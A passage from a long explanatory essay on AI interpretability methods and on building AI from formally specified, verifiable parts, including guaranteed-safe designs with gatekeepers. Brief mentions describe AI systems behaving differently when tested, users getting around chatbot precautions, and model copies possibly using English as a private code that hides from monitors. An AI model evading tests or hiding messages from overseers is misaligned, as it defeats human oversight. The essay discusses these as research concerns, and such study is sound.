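| Corrupted input (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| (0, 1) with h₁ patched | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 1) with h₂ patched | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
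| Corrupted input (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| (0, 0) with h₁ patched | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 0) with h₂ patched | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Patching h₁ into the run on (0, 1) raises the output from 0 to 2, and patching h₂ leaves it at 0. The second result is weak evidence about h₂, because x₂ was 1 in both inputs and the patch replaced a 1 with a 1. With (0, 0) as the corrupted input, the patch changes h₂ from 0 to 1, and the output still doesn't change.

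The choice of corrupted input matters just as much in a language model. The model should complete the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A researcher might replace "Dallas" with "Oakland" to make the corrupted input, and let M be the model's score for "Austin" minus its score for "Sacramento". Patches between these runs can reveal which activations carry information that depends on the city, but not how the model represents that the question asks for a capital, because that part of the prompt is the same in both runs.

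The score can also mislead. If the clean and corrupted outputs are close together, the formula divides by a number near zero, and a patched run can overshoot the clean one and score above 1. Results can also change with how the researcher corrupts the input and with the choice of M, which is one reason Hu and colleagues treat measurement choices as part of the evidence.

### From a part that matters to a part with a role

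Even a clean result from an ablation or a patch doesn't establish what the part does. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches. When experimenters suddenly silenced one region involved in song, the birds' singing broke down at once, but birds with a permanent lesion there recovered after a while. The sudden silencing had disrupted circuits downstream, so it was a poor guide to the region's own function. Artificial networks have a similar problem, because how much other components compensate for an ablated one varies between inputs.

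Their remedy is to state which operation the part performs, then work out what else should happen if that is true. The hypothesis should predict where and when an intervention will have an effect, which downstream quantities will change, and which will stay the same.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to look for parts of a network whose roles someone can state. A researcher can start from a concept and search the network for whatever corresponds to it, as with a probe. Or they can break the network into parts first, describe each part, and test the descriptions. The second way can turn up concepts that nobody thought to look for, but the result depends on how the researcher divides the network.

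The sparse autoencoder, the best-known tool for this second way, has two parts, an encoder E and a decoder D. The encoder turns the activations h into a much longer list of numbers, z, most of which should be zero. Each entry of z has its own direction in the space of activations, and the decoder adds up these directions, each multiplied by its entry, to rebuild h. Training minimises

L = ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where z = E(h)

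averaged over a large sample of activations. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in z and multiplies the sum by λ, a number the researcher chooses, so every active entry has a cost.

The example of two neurons holding five concepts at the corners of a pentagon shows why the sparsity term is necessary. The activations for "dog" were (1, 0). An autoencoder with one entry for each concept can rebuild them exactly from "dog" at strength 1, with a penalty of λ, or from the two neighbouring concepts at strength 1.62 each, with a penalty of 3.24λ. Both answers have zero reconstruction error, so only the sparsity term gives the right one, "dog" alone, a lower loss. The decoder's directions must have a fixed length, or training could avoid the penalty by making z tiny and the directions long.

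The penalty has a side effect called shrinkage. With "dog" at strength z, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 1 − λ/2. If λ is 0.2, the autoencoder gives "dog" a strength of 0.9 instead of 1. Some newer versions drop the penalty, keep the k largest entries for each input, and set the rest to zero. Barez and colleagues report that k is commonly between 32 and 150.

The idea behind these tools came partly from neuroscience. In the 1990s, Olshausen and Field decomposed natural images into sparse combinations of basic pieces, and the result matched the activity of cells in the primary visual cortex surprisingly well.

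A sparse autoencoder produces a long list of unlabelled directions. Researchers, or language models working for them, label each one by reading the passages on which it is most active. People usually call a labelled direction a feature. In a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10 to 50% of the directions never or hardly ever activate, so they may be useless. The labels can also be subtly wrong. A feature labelled as detecting words that start with S may stay inactive on "short" because a separate feature covers that word. When the concept is known beforehand and labelled examples exist, simple probes have detected it better than sparse autoencoders, so autoencoders are most useful for exploration.

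A label based on what activates a feature doesn't describe how the feature affects the model's output. To test this effect, researchers add the feature's direction to the model's activations, which is called steering, and check whether the output changes as they would expect from the label.

### Attribution graphs

Knowing what each part does doesn't explain how the parts work together. Neuroscientists sometimes use a wiring diagram to study this, but He and colleagues point out that a complete map of the neurons and connections of the worm *C. elegans* was not enough to explain how its nervous system produces its behaviour.

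Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice in which combining interventions revealed more than a single intervention did. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons in both halves of a motor area show activity that predicts the movement. When Li and colleagues briefly silenced one half in 2016, its activity soon returned to its earlier pattern. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. So either half can hold the plan on its own, and a half that still holds it can restore the other.

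Circuit tracing aims to find circuits in a trained network. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka treat the network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and weights as connections, and define a circuit as the smallest subgraph that performs a given task. A well-known example, the induction circuit, helps a language model continue a repeated sequence such as A B C A B. It consists of two attention heads, components that move information from one token to another. The earlier head adds to each token information about the token before it, so the C is marked as following a B. When the model reaches the second B, the later head finds the C by that mark and raises its score as the next token.

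Researchers can search for circuits with path patching, which replaces the value that travels along a single connection. An automated method called ACDC works backwards from the output, patching each connection in a separate run and discarding those with little effect. Edge attribution patching is faster because it estimates all the effects from two ordinary runs and one backward calculation. It multiplies the change in each activation by the rate at which the output responds to it. For h₁ in the toy network that gives 1 × 2 = 2, which is exact because the network is linear, but in real networks the result is an approximation. According to Barez and colleagues, the circuits that researchers find typically explain 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour.

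The nodes in these circuits are often whole attention heads or layers, which aren't easy to understand. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore first built an imitation of the model out of features. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts the output of the model's neurons instead of reconstructing its own input. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the neurons' output at that layer and every later one. As with a sparse autoencoder, training minimizes reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024, has 30 million features.

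Swapping these features in for the neurons gives what Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement model. On its own, it is a rough copy of the original. For a smaller 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original's in half of a test set that excluded the easy cases. So for each prompt they want to explain, they make a local version by adding error nodes, which correct the features' errors on that prompt, and fixing the attention patterns at their values in the original model. The local version gives exactly the original's output, though possibly by a different mechanism.

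An attribution graph is a diagram of this local version at work on one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error nodes and the possible outputs. The strength of the connection from a source s to a target t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the combined weight of all the direct routes between them. The incoming connections add up to the target's activation, before the feature applies its threshold. In the toy network with the input (1, 1), the output has a connection of strength 1 × 2 = 2 from h₁ and one of 1 × 0 = 0 from h₂, which add up to the output of 2.

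A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues prune it to about a tenth of its nodes, which reduces the share of the behaviour it explains by only 20%. Researchers then group features with related meanings by hand. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why it moved.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

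A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of the prompts was the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model correctly answered "Austin", and the researchers wanted to know whether it had worked out the state first or simply memorised the answer. The graph contained both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin", and there was also a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

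A graph describes the imitation, so Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis. They tested this one by intervening in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it gave answers that weren't capitals. They then found the California features using the Oakland version of the prompt. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

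Hu and colleagues ask for predictions like these, which cover both what should change and what shouldn't. Lindsey and colleagues explain that some effects on other features are bound to agree with the graph because of how the interventions work, so they give most weight to changes in the model's answers. The switch to Sacramento is therefore the best evidence that the model used a representation of the state to reach its answer.

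The Dallas example was one of their successes, and they say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) tested whether the Dallas result was a fluke, using 100 similar questions, half about US states and half about countries. Its pipeline uses language models to group and label the features, which people had done by hand. In 97 of the questions, it found a group of features for the intermediate state or country. Suppressing the group lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling its strength raised it, even on questions the model had originally got wrong.

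### Putting activations into words

Attribution graphs take skill to read, and their features need labels to be understood. Other methods skip the features and try to express the activations directly in words. Like probes, most of these methods provide evidence only that information is present, unless researchers add an intervention.

The simplest way to translate a language model's activations into tokens is the logit lens, which dates from 2020. A language model's last step turns its final activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies that step to the activations of an earlier layer, to see which tokens would score highest if the model stopped there. But earlier layers may represent information differently from the final layer. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, first multiplies the activations by a matrix that describes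 how, on average, changing them affects the final layer.

*MicroLens* (2026) used both lenses on the Dallas prompt in Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model with 34 layers. At the word "Dallas", the Jacobian lens read "Texas" from layer 7 onwards, and the logit lens only from layer 22. Replacing Texas with California at that word made the model answer "Sacramento", which agrees with the result from a different tool on Claude. In 92% of the 25 US questions that Gemma answered correctly, the state appeared before the capital. Most of its mistakes also fit a two-step process, because it gave the state instead of the capital, such as "Florida" for Tampa.

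A lens gives only single tokens. To get sentences, researchers use language models as translators. In a method called Patchscopes, they copy an activation into a prompt designed to make the model repeat the activation's content, then read the output. Models aren't trained for this task, so the results can be distorted. Other researchers therefore train a copy of the model to answer questions about activations, using cases where they already know the answer, such as an activation they saved just after telling the model to reply with "triumphant hubris". This training limits the translators to the kinds of information that researchers could label.

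Natural language autoencoders don't need known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a description z. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average of

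‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. This is the reconstruction term of a sparse autoencoder, with a passage of English in place of the list of features. They measure success as the share of the variation in the activations that survives the round trip, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect. The two copies begin by practising on summaries of text, which gets them to about 0.3 or 0.4, and further training brings them to between 0.6 and 0.8.

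Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a plain-language account of the method, explains that nobody can directly check whether a description is accurate, so the company treats a description as good if it produces an accurate reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the score compares lists of numbers, so it doesn't measure whether anything in the description is true. In principle, the two copies could score well by using English words as a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the objective requires readable descriptions and rely on the practice with summaries and an extra penalty to keep them readable.

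They also tested a description by editing it and intervening on the model. Lindsey and colleagues had found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active before it began the second line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same couplet to a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the description of its activations at the line break also mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, and "habit" to "house", passed the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activations. When the intervention was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although it worked only about half the time. The experiment shows that editing the description can change the output to match. It is less convincing as evidence that the original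 description was accurate, because a strong intervention towards "mouse" might have changed the rhyme anyway.

The descriptions contain errors. For example, a description of a text about a historical dynasty might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and that claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the rate of false claims does not fall with more training.

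In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced false claims with a set of extensions that also let the method draw on several layers and positions at once. They tested whether the descriptions could help an auditor bring out knowledge that a model holds but hasn't stated, notice that a hint had misled it, or catch it silently making something up. Performance on every test improved early in training, but on some tests it got worse with further training. Reconstruction normally keeps improving with more training, so a better reconstruction score doesn't guarantee a more useful description.

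## The case for building from formally specified parts

Probes, ablations and natural language autoencoders start from a finished network and produce descriptions of its parts, and those descriptions may be wrong. A programmer can work in the opposite order, writing the description first and then building a part that meets it. People who want AI systems built this way argue that if every part has a stated meaning, an engineer can reason about one part without studying the whole system, and can work out what the whole will do from the descriptions of its parts.

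### Modules that hide their insides

In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave the classic reasons for building systems from formally specified parts. One of his examples was a machine that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. Trying every possible pair would have taken the machine more than 10,000 years, so nobody could be sure it always multiplied correctly without looking at how it was built.

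Dijkstra also made an argument about program size. If a program has N parts, and each has probability p of being correct, the chance that the whole program is correct is about pᴺ. With 100 parts that are each 99% likely to be correct, that chance is 37%. With 1,000 parts, it is about 1 in 23,000. So the author of a large program needs to be almost certain about each part, and needs a structure in which checking the parts one at a time is enough.

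In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), David Parnas considered how to divide a system into parts. His example was a program that makes an index. It reads lines of text, repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end to get every rotation, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. The obvious design has one module for each step, but then every module depends on how the program stores the text in memory, so a programmer who changes the storage has to rewrite them all.

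Parnas recommended putting each design decision that is difficult or likely to change in its own module, hidden from the others. For example, one module might store lines of text, and the rest of the program could reach them only through a few listed operations, such as asking for a particular character of a particular word. If a programmer changes how the lines are stored, the other modules keep working because they don't depend on it.

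A trained network has no such boundaries. Training adjusts each layer to whatever the other layers compute, and a later neuron can use an earlier one's activation in any way that reduces the error, with no specification of what that activation should represent.

### Proving a withdrawal

Parnas's modules need an exact way to state what each part requires and what it guarantees. The British computer scientist Tony Hoare had supplied one in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). In today's notation, he wrote

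{P} C {Q}

where P is the precondition, C is the program and Q is the postcondition. It means that if P is true before C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards.

Take a routine that withdraws money from a bank account:

- Precondition: 0 ≤ amount ≤ balance
- Program: balance := balance − amount
- Postcondition: new balance = old balance − amount, and new balance ≥ 0

By Hoare's rule for assignments, anything that must be true of the balance after the assignment must be true of "balance − amount" before it. The first half of the postcondition then becomes "old balance − amount = old balance − amount", which is always true. The second half becomes "balance − amount ≥ 0", or "amount ≤ balance", which the precondition guarantees. The proof covers every possible balance and amount, which no number of test withdrawals could do.

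The proof didn't use the other half of the precondition, 0 ≤ amount. Without it, a customer could withdraw −50 and end up 50 richer, and the postcondition would still be true. A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, so it would miss this error unless the programmer also required that the new balance be no higher than the old one. The proof would then need both halves of the precondition.

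To join two steps, Hoare gave a rule:

if {P} C₁ {R} and {R} C₂ {Q}, then {P} C₁; C₂ {Q}

The condition R has to be both what the first step guarantees and what the second step requires. Suppose the bank charges a fee of 2 after each withdrawal and still doesn't allow negative balances. The fee step is

{balance ≥ 2} balance := balance − 2 {balance ≥ 0}

but the withdrawal guarantees only that the balance is at least 0. The two proofs don't join, and the programmer can see why without running anything: a customer who has 100 and withdraws 100 would end up at −2. The repair is to change the withdrawal's precondition to 0 ≤ amount ≤ balance − 2. The withdrawal then leaves at least 2, the fee step has what it needs, and the joined proof shows that the balance never goes below zero.

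The combined proof relies only on what each step requires and guarantees, so another programmer could completely rewrite the withdrawal and prove the same statement about the new version without changing the proof of the fee.

Labels on neurons don't combine the way formal specifications do. A label such as "responds to pointed objects" sets no conditions on a neuron's input and guarantees nothing about its output, so you can't combine two accurate labels into a statement about what the two neurons do together. Nanda raised this worry about Cammarata's neurons, and specified parts are designed to avoid the problem.

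### What it took to verify a kernel

An operating system's kernel controls which programs can use memory and other resources, so one fault in it can expose everything else on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel cut down to the essentials. Klein and colleagues described the proof of its correctness in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009).

The seL4 operating-system kernel has three descriptions. The most abstract states what each operation should do, the next states how, and the last is the C code, about 8,700 lines. A proof of about 200,000 lines, checked by a program called Isabelle, shows that the more abstract descriptions allow everything the C code can do. The kernel therefore never crashes, never writes past the end of a block of memory and never gets stuck in an endless loop. The proof work exposed 144 bugs in the C code, which had already been tested and put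 to some use.

The 2009 proof assumed that the C compiler, the hardware, about 600 lines of assembly code and the code that starts the kernel were correct. Later work removed the need to assume the compiler was correct for one type of processor, by proving that the compiled program matches the C code.

The kernel took a great deal of work for its size. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), puts the effort at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. Klein and colleagues spent about two person-years designing and writing the kernel, and about 20 on the proof and its tools. CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that it translates programs correctly, took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof.

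The parts of a kernel are also harder to separate than a withdrawal and a fee. When Klein and colleagues added a feature that changed less than 5% of the code, proving the kernel correct again took about a person-year. Many of a kernel's operations touch the same data, so each has to preserve the conditions that all the others rely on. The best-known verified system therefore only partly fulfils Dijkstra's hope that people could check the parts one at a time.

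Still, verified software has held up against deliberate attacks. From 2012 to 2017, the US defence research agency DARPA ran a programme called HACMS that built verified flight-control software, including for a helicopter that carries people. Expert attackers could not break it, according to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026).

### Russell's well-founded AI

A kernel has a definite job that someone can write down. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, wants to build AI in a similar way. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, an interview with the foundation that funds the work, he calls an AI system "well-founded" if people can understand rigorously how it works, what it knows, what it wants and what it will do. His slides, *Safe AI* (2023), add the engineering requirements that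 the whole system's properties follow from well-defined components and how they fit together, and that it all run on verified software.

Russell's preferred material is the probabilistic program, an ordinary program that can also make random choices. It describes how the facts in some situation could have come about, and a general procedure then reasons backwards from what someone has observed to the probable causes. A tiny example could diagnose a faulty cash register:

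```
broken = true with probability 0.01
if broken:  wrong_total = true with probability 0.5
otherwise:  wrong_total = true with probability 0.01
```

The probability that the register is broken and gives a wrong total is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, and the probability that it works but gives a wrong total is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. If a customer reports a wrong total, the chance that the register is broken is therefore 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.0099), or about 34%. Every number in the program has a meaning, so if the diagnosis is bad, someone can check whether working registers really give wrong totals 1% of the time and, if not, change that line.

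The approach has worked on a serious problem. The organisation that listens for nuclear tests has to turn signals from seismic stations around the world into a list of earthquakes and explosions, and Russell and his colleagues built a system for it to do this. Their model has separate parts for how often seismic events happen, how waves travel through the earth and how likely a station is to detect them, so a geophysicist can check each part. In tests it was more accurate than the software then in use and found events that human analysts had missed. But the physics of earthquakes was well understood before anyone wrote the program, and we don't have a comparable understanding of conversation or office work.

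Russell's larger claim, in Schmidt Sciences' *Stuart Russell*, is that a general-purpose system has to know things and reason with them. The inventors of the gravitational-wave detector LIGO, for example, used their knowledge of physics rather than billions of examples of such detectors. The same page calls the project an alternative bet to deep learning, though Russell doesn't expect one approach to eliminate the other. In a lecture summarised by Russell and Delcker, he predicted that probabilistic programming and deep learning would merge. DARPA is funding similar work through its CLARA programme, which invites researchers to combine learned components with logical reasoning components in systems whose behaviour they can prove things about (Daigle 2026, *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*).

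### A trained network behind a checked gate

The most developed version of the position allows the intelligent part to be trained rather than built by hand. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues including Russell and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, describes a design in which a trained network proposes what to do and a separate component judges the proposal.

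The bank account gives a miniature version. Suppose a trained network decides how much money to move, and its answer goes through this routine:

```
amount = network's answer
if 0 ≤ amount ≤ balance:
    balance = balance - amount
otherwise:
    do nothing
```

Whatever the network answers, the balance can't go below zero. The proof is the same as before, because the test in the second line establishes the precondition. The proof doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it remains valid if someone retrains the network or replaces it with a much more capable one. The network might still make foolish withdrawals, which the proof doesn't rule out.

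This example is easy because the balance is a number inside the program. Most harm happens outside the program, where an action's effects depend on how the world responds. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore define a guaranteed safe system by three components.

| Component | What it does | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings | A trained simulator that nobody can read | Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited |
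| Safety specification | States which effects are acceptable | A rule in ordinary English that another AI interprets | Formal rules built from parts that people have audited |
| Verifier | Shows how far the AI meets the specification, given the world model | A few improvised tests | A proven upper limit on the chance of failure |

An earlier paper by Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, gives an example of a specification. Stripped of its notation, it is

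P(someone comes to harm if the AI acts, and would not have if it did nothing) < 1/10,000

The test should compare the AI's actions with doing nothing, because an AI that manages a power grid shouldn't fail over a storm that would have cut people off anyway. To calculate either outcome, the verifier needs a model of the grid, the weather and the customers.

The verifier might check a controller once, before anyone switches it on, or check each of its outputs before it takes effect. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring the system while it runs, for signs that the world model has stopped matching reality. They recommend keeping a simple backup ready to take over, since just switching off a system can be unsafe, as with software that is steering a moving car.

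Proponents of this approach give two reasons why testing isn't enough. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation before its release, but users found ways around its precautions within a day. A capable system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave differently. They also compare AI with bridges. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a better theory of structures.

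Some interpretability researchers hope to extract a readable set of rules from a trained network and prove things about those rules. Dalrymple and colleagues argue against relying on this, because a description of the world that is good enough to judge actions may be much easier to write and read than the policy that chooses them. The rules of chess, for example, are far simpler than any method for playing chess well, and the axioms of geometry are far simpler than a program that is good at proving theorems in geometry. Dalrymple and colleagues grant that this is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies. The rules of chess fully describe a chess program's world, but a household robot's world contains people, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a model of human behaviour that was both readable and highly accurate. They suggest that the model could list the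 different things a person might do, and the verifier could check the robot's behaviour against all of them. That keeps the model readable, but a list long enough to be safe may also rule out a lot of useful behaviour.

### ARIA's programme and its change of course

ARIA, which funds research too risky for most other funders, has spent more on this idea than any other public body that has described its plans. Dalrymple designed and directed its £59 million programme. In his 2024 thesis, he proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only within agreed limits, and he planned work to address three doubts about it. ARIA would build a language and tools for domain experts to formally specify safety in the real world, which some people thought impossible. It would train an AI to meet such a specification and test whether the result was competitive, which some people doubted. It would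 also put a gatekeeper to work on a real problem, such as balancing an electricity grid, because some people thought nobody would use one.

The larger aim was political. Dalrymple calculated that countries and companies might find it in their own interest to agree to this route if AI inside such gates could deliver at least 5% of the value of unconstrained AI and help defend against dangerous AI in under 15 years.

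In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple explained why the agency had cancelled the machine learning part. Over the previous 12 months, every leading model had been more capable than he expected. The abilities that ARIA had planned to pay a special team to develop now seemed likely to arrive anyway, and he thought it more likely than not that he would have to reject every applicant. He quickly agreed when the agency's chief technology officer suggested stopping, and the £18 million for that team went to the tools instead.

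ARIA then dropped its plan for a second round of applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA had originally assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, but rapid progress proved that assumption wrong. The gatekeeper was meant to be a safer way to use powerful models than an open chat service, but open services became available before it did.

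Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a revised thesis in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that an international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely to arrive in time, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. Fleets of AI agents would write software, hardware designs and control systems that come with proofs, and people would mostly examine the specifications. ARIA has since given £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, which run until November 2027. Their targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA's call for proposals set a cycle of six weeks to build and verify something, one week for an independent team to attack it and one week to choose the next target.

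By 2026, ARIA's programme had partly retreated from its 2024 aim of putting the most capable AI systems behind a checked gate. It now mainly wants to use those systems to build ordinary software that is much harder to break. ARIA's reasons are the speed of AI progress and the state of international politics, neither of which suggests that the gate cannot work, though nobody has yet shown that it can work for a general-purpose assistant.

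### Hand-built systems that lost to learned ones

The history of expert systems provides a strong argument against building AI from parts that people have specified. Companies invested heavily in these systems in the 1980s. They applied rules that programmers had written down after talking to specialists. One of the most successful, XCON, worked out which components belonged in each order for the computer maker DEC. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported in 1987 that it had grown to 6,200 rules, that about half of them changed every year, and that they were becoming harder to change. Russell himself told the Carnegie Council (2020) that the boom of the mid-1980s "fizzled out" because the technology wasn't robust enough for real applications.

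Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that the same pattern recurred in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers kept building their own understanding of the problem into their programs, which helped at first and satisfied them, but progress levelled off. Simpler methods that could use more and more computing power, through search or learning, then overtook those programs.

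The chess program Stockfish gives an unusually clean measurement of how much performance can be lost by using parts that people can inspect, because its developers test each change over many thousands of games. Until August 2020 it scored positions with a hand-written formula, which added up terms for things like the pieces on the board, the safety of the king and how far the pawns had advanced. Anyone who disagreed with a score could check the terms one by one. That month the developers added a small neural network trained on millions of positions that the older Stockfish had scored by looking several moves ahead. The network gained roughly 90 Elo rating points, so the new version would score about 63% against the old one. Stockfish was already far better than any human, and a typical improvement gave it only a few points. In 2023 the developers deleted the hand-written formula.

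But Stockfish's developers used a neural network to replace only the code that judges positions. Programmers still write the code that generates legal moves and searches through them, so Stockfish never makes an illegal move, whatever the network outputs. The developers used training for the part that nobody knew how to write well and kept handwritten code for the part that was easy to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues want the same division of labour for safety.

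### Whether written rules would be easier to read

The essay *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, from the forum LessWrong, argues that a hand-written program as capable as a modern language model would be no easier for people to understand than a trained network. The title refers to a common complaint on the forum that trained networks are huge tables of numbers nobody can read.

The essay makes the case in three steps. First, every known intelligent system, animal or machine, consists of a very large number of simple connected units, and networks took only a few years to overtake hand-designed systems that had taken years to develop. Second, today's networks are about the easiest of these systems to study, because their units run in step and anyone can copy and inspect their numbers, which isn't possible with a brain. Third, most of the difficulty in understanding them comes from what they learn.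 A model that predicts all kinds of human writing has to represent everything people write about, so any other kind of model that predicted it equally well would be just as complicated.

The steps are not equally convincing. Evolution could only improve brains by small changes, so its failure to produce a system with written rules is little evidence about whether people could. The third step is the most important, and the essay calls it "deeply obvious" without offering a test. It is plausible, and XCON supports it, since its maintainers struggled with 6,200 rules written in something close to English. Even Stockfish's formula was less readable than it looked, because developers had set many of its numbers automatically by trying small changes in thousands of games. But the argument shows only that a capable model would be complicated. Equally complicated systems can differ in how easily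 someone can find the part responsible for an error, which is why some researchers train networks under constraints meant to keep their parts readable.

The argument also doesn't directly apply to the gatekeeper, because a component that checks, say, whether a withdrawal exceeds the balance doesn't need to represent everything that people write about. The difficulty returns when the specification is broad. To check that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, the verifier would need a model of how people act on advice and what happens to them afterwards, and that model might be as hard to read as the chatbot. So the case for specified parts is strong when the thing to be prevented is simple to state, and weakens as it gets harder to specify.

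Dalrymple had already accepted much of Sutton's lesson. His 2024 thesis quotes *The Bitter Lesson* to argue that people should design a language in which AI systems can write models of the world, and then audit the results, rather than try to write down the contents of the world themselves. This answers the historical objection only if AI can write such models, which it could not do until recently.

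### AI systems that write the proofs

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a program of a few hundred lines can do the checking, and people can read a program that short. A wrong proof fails the check, so whoever found the proof doesn't need to be trustworthy. Even an AI system that makes things up, and is therefore a bad source of facts, can be a good source of proofs.

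In 2025 researchers tested whether AI models, given only a formal specification, could write a program and a proof that the program met it. The test covered 12,504 specifications. According to ARIA's call for proposals, general-purpose models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in a language called Dafny, 44% in Verus, which works with the programming language Rust, and 27% in Lean. Much of the difference comes from the tools, since Dafny hands most of the routine reasoning to an automatic solver and Lean leaves more of it to whoever writes the proof. Most of the tasks were small, and the models didn't have to write the specifications. Models have improved a great deal since then.

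In 2026 the proofs began to cover software that people use. Ammann describes how the team behind Lean used a general-purpose AI, with no special training in proving theorems, to rewrite in Lean the compression library zlib, which is in practically every computer. The team has a proof that compressing any file and then decompressing it gives back exactly the original.

Google DeepMind then took on a harder target, the protocol that protects messages in the app Signal. In four weeks, its system AlphaProof Code proved several of the protocol's security guarantees, as UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports. It also identified flaws that Signal had long since fixed in older versions of the protocol, and showed that no proof was possible while they remained. This is a good sign that its successful proofs were meaningful. The project covered only parts of the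 protocol, not the whole app. People reviewed the work at key stages, and earlier verification by Signal's own developers made it faster. Google has not disclosed the cost.

ARIA's budgets give a rough idea of what the agency now expects the work to require. It asked for teams of two to four people on projects of 10 to 15 months, with up to £200,000 of computing for every eight weeks. That is at most five person-years to verify components that people could put into real use, compared with 27 for seL4. This is a funder's expectation, not yet a result, and some of the components are easier to verify than a kernel. But if the effort fell this much, it would remove the main practical reason so few programmers have proved their software correct.

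Having AI systems write the proofs would also change what proofs are for. Dijkstra wanted programmers to develop a program and its proof together so that they would understand the program. When an AI system writes both, nobody has to understand either. People know that the program meets its specification, but they may understand how it works no better than they understand a trained network. Ammann recognises this in her revised thesis, and devotes much of it to helping people write and audit specifications, which they now have to trust. She also warns that getting the specification right for a real system "remains genuinely hard", and making proofs easier to produce does not change that.

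## Networks trained to have readable parts

Developers train networks on examples because most of what people want from AI is hard to specify. Nobody can write down exactly which sentence should follow another, for instance. Some researchers still train networks this way but restrict what training can produce, hoping that people will be able to read the result. The restriction makes a network less capable, so the case for it depends on how much ability the network loses and how readable its parts turn out to be.

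### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known argument for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. People often explain such a model with a second, simpler one that imitates it. Rudin objects that the imitation must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the original, no one would need the original. If it matches 90% of the time, it misdescribes one decision in ten, and the person affected can't tell whether theirs is one of those.

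Her alternative is to train a readable model from the start. US courts have used a proprietary tool called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Rudin and her collaborators wrote a program that searches for the best short list of rules, and from records in Broward County, Florida, it produced this one:

```
if age is 18-20 and sex is male: predict arrest
otherwise, if age is 21-23 and there are 2-3 prior offences: predict arrest
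otherwise, if there are more than 3 prior offences: predict arrest
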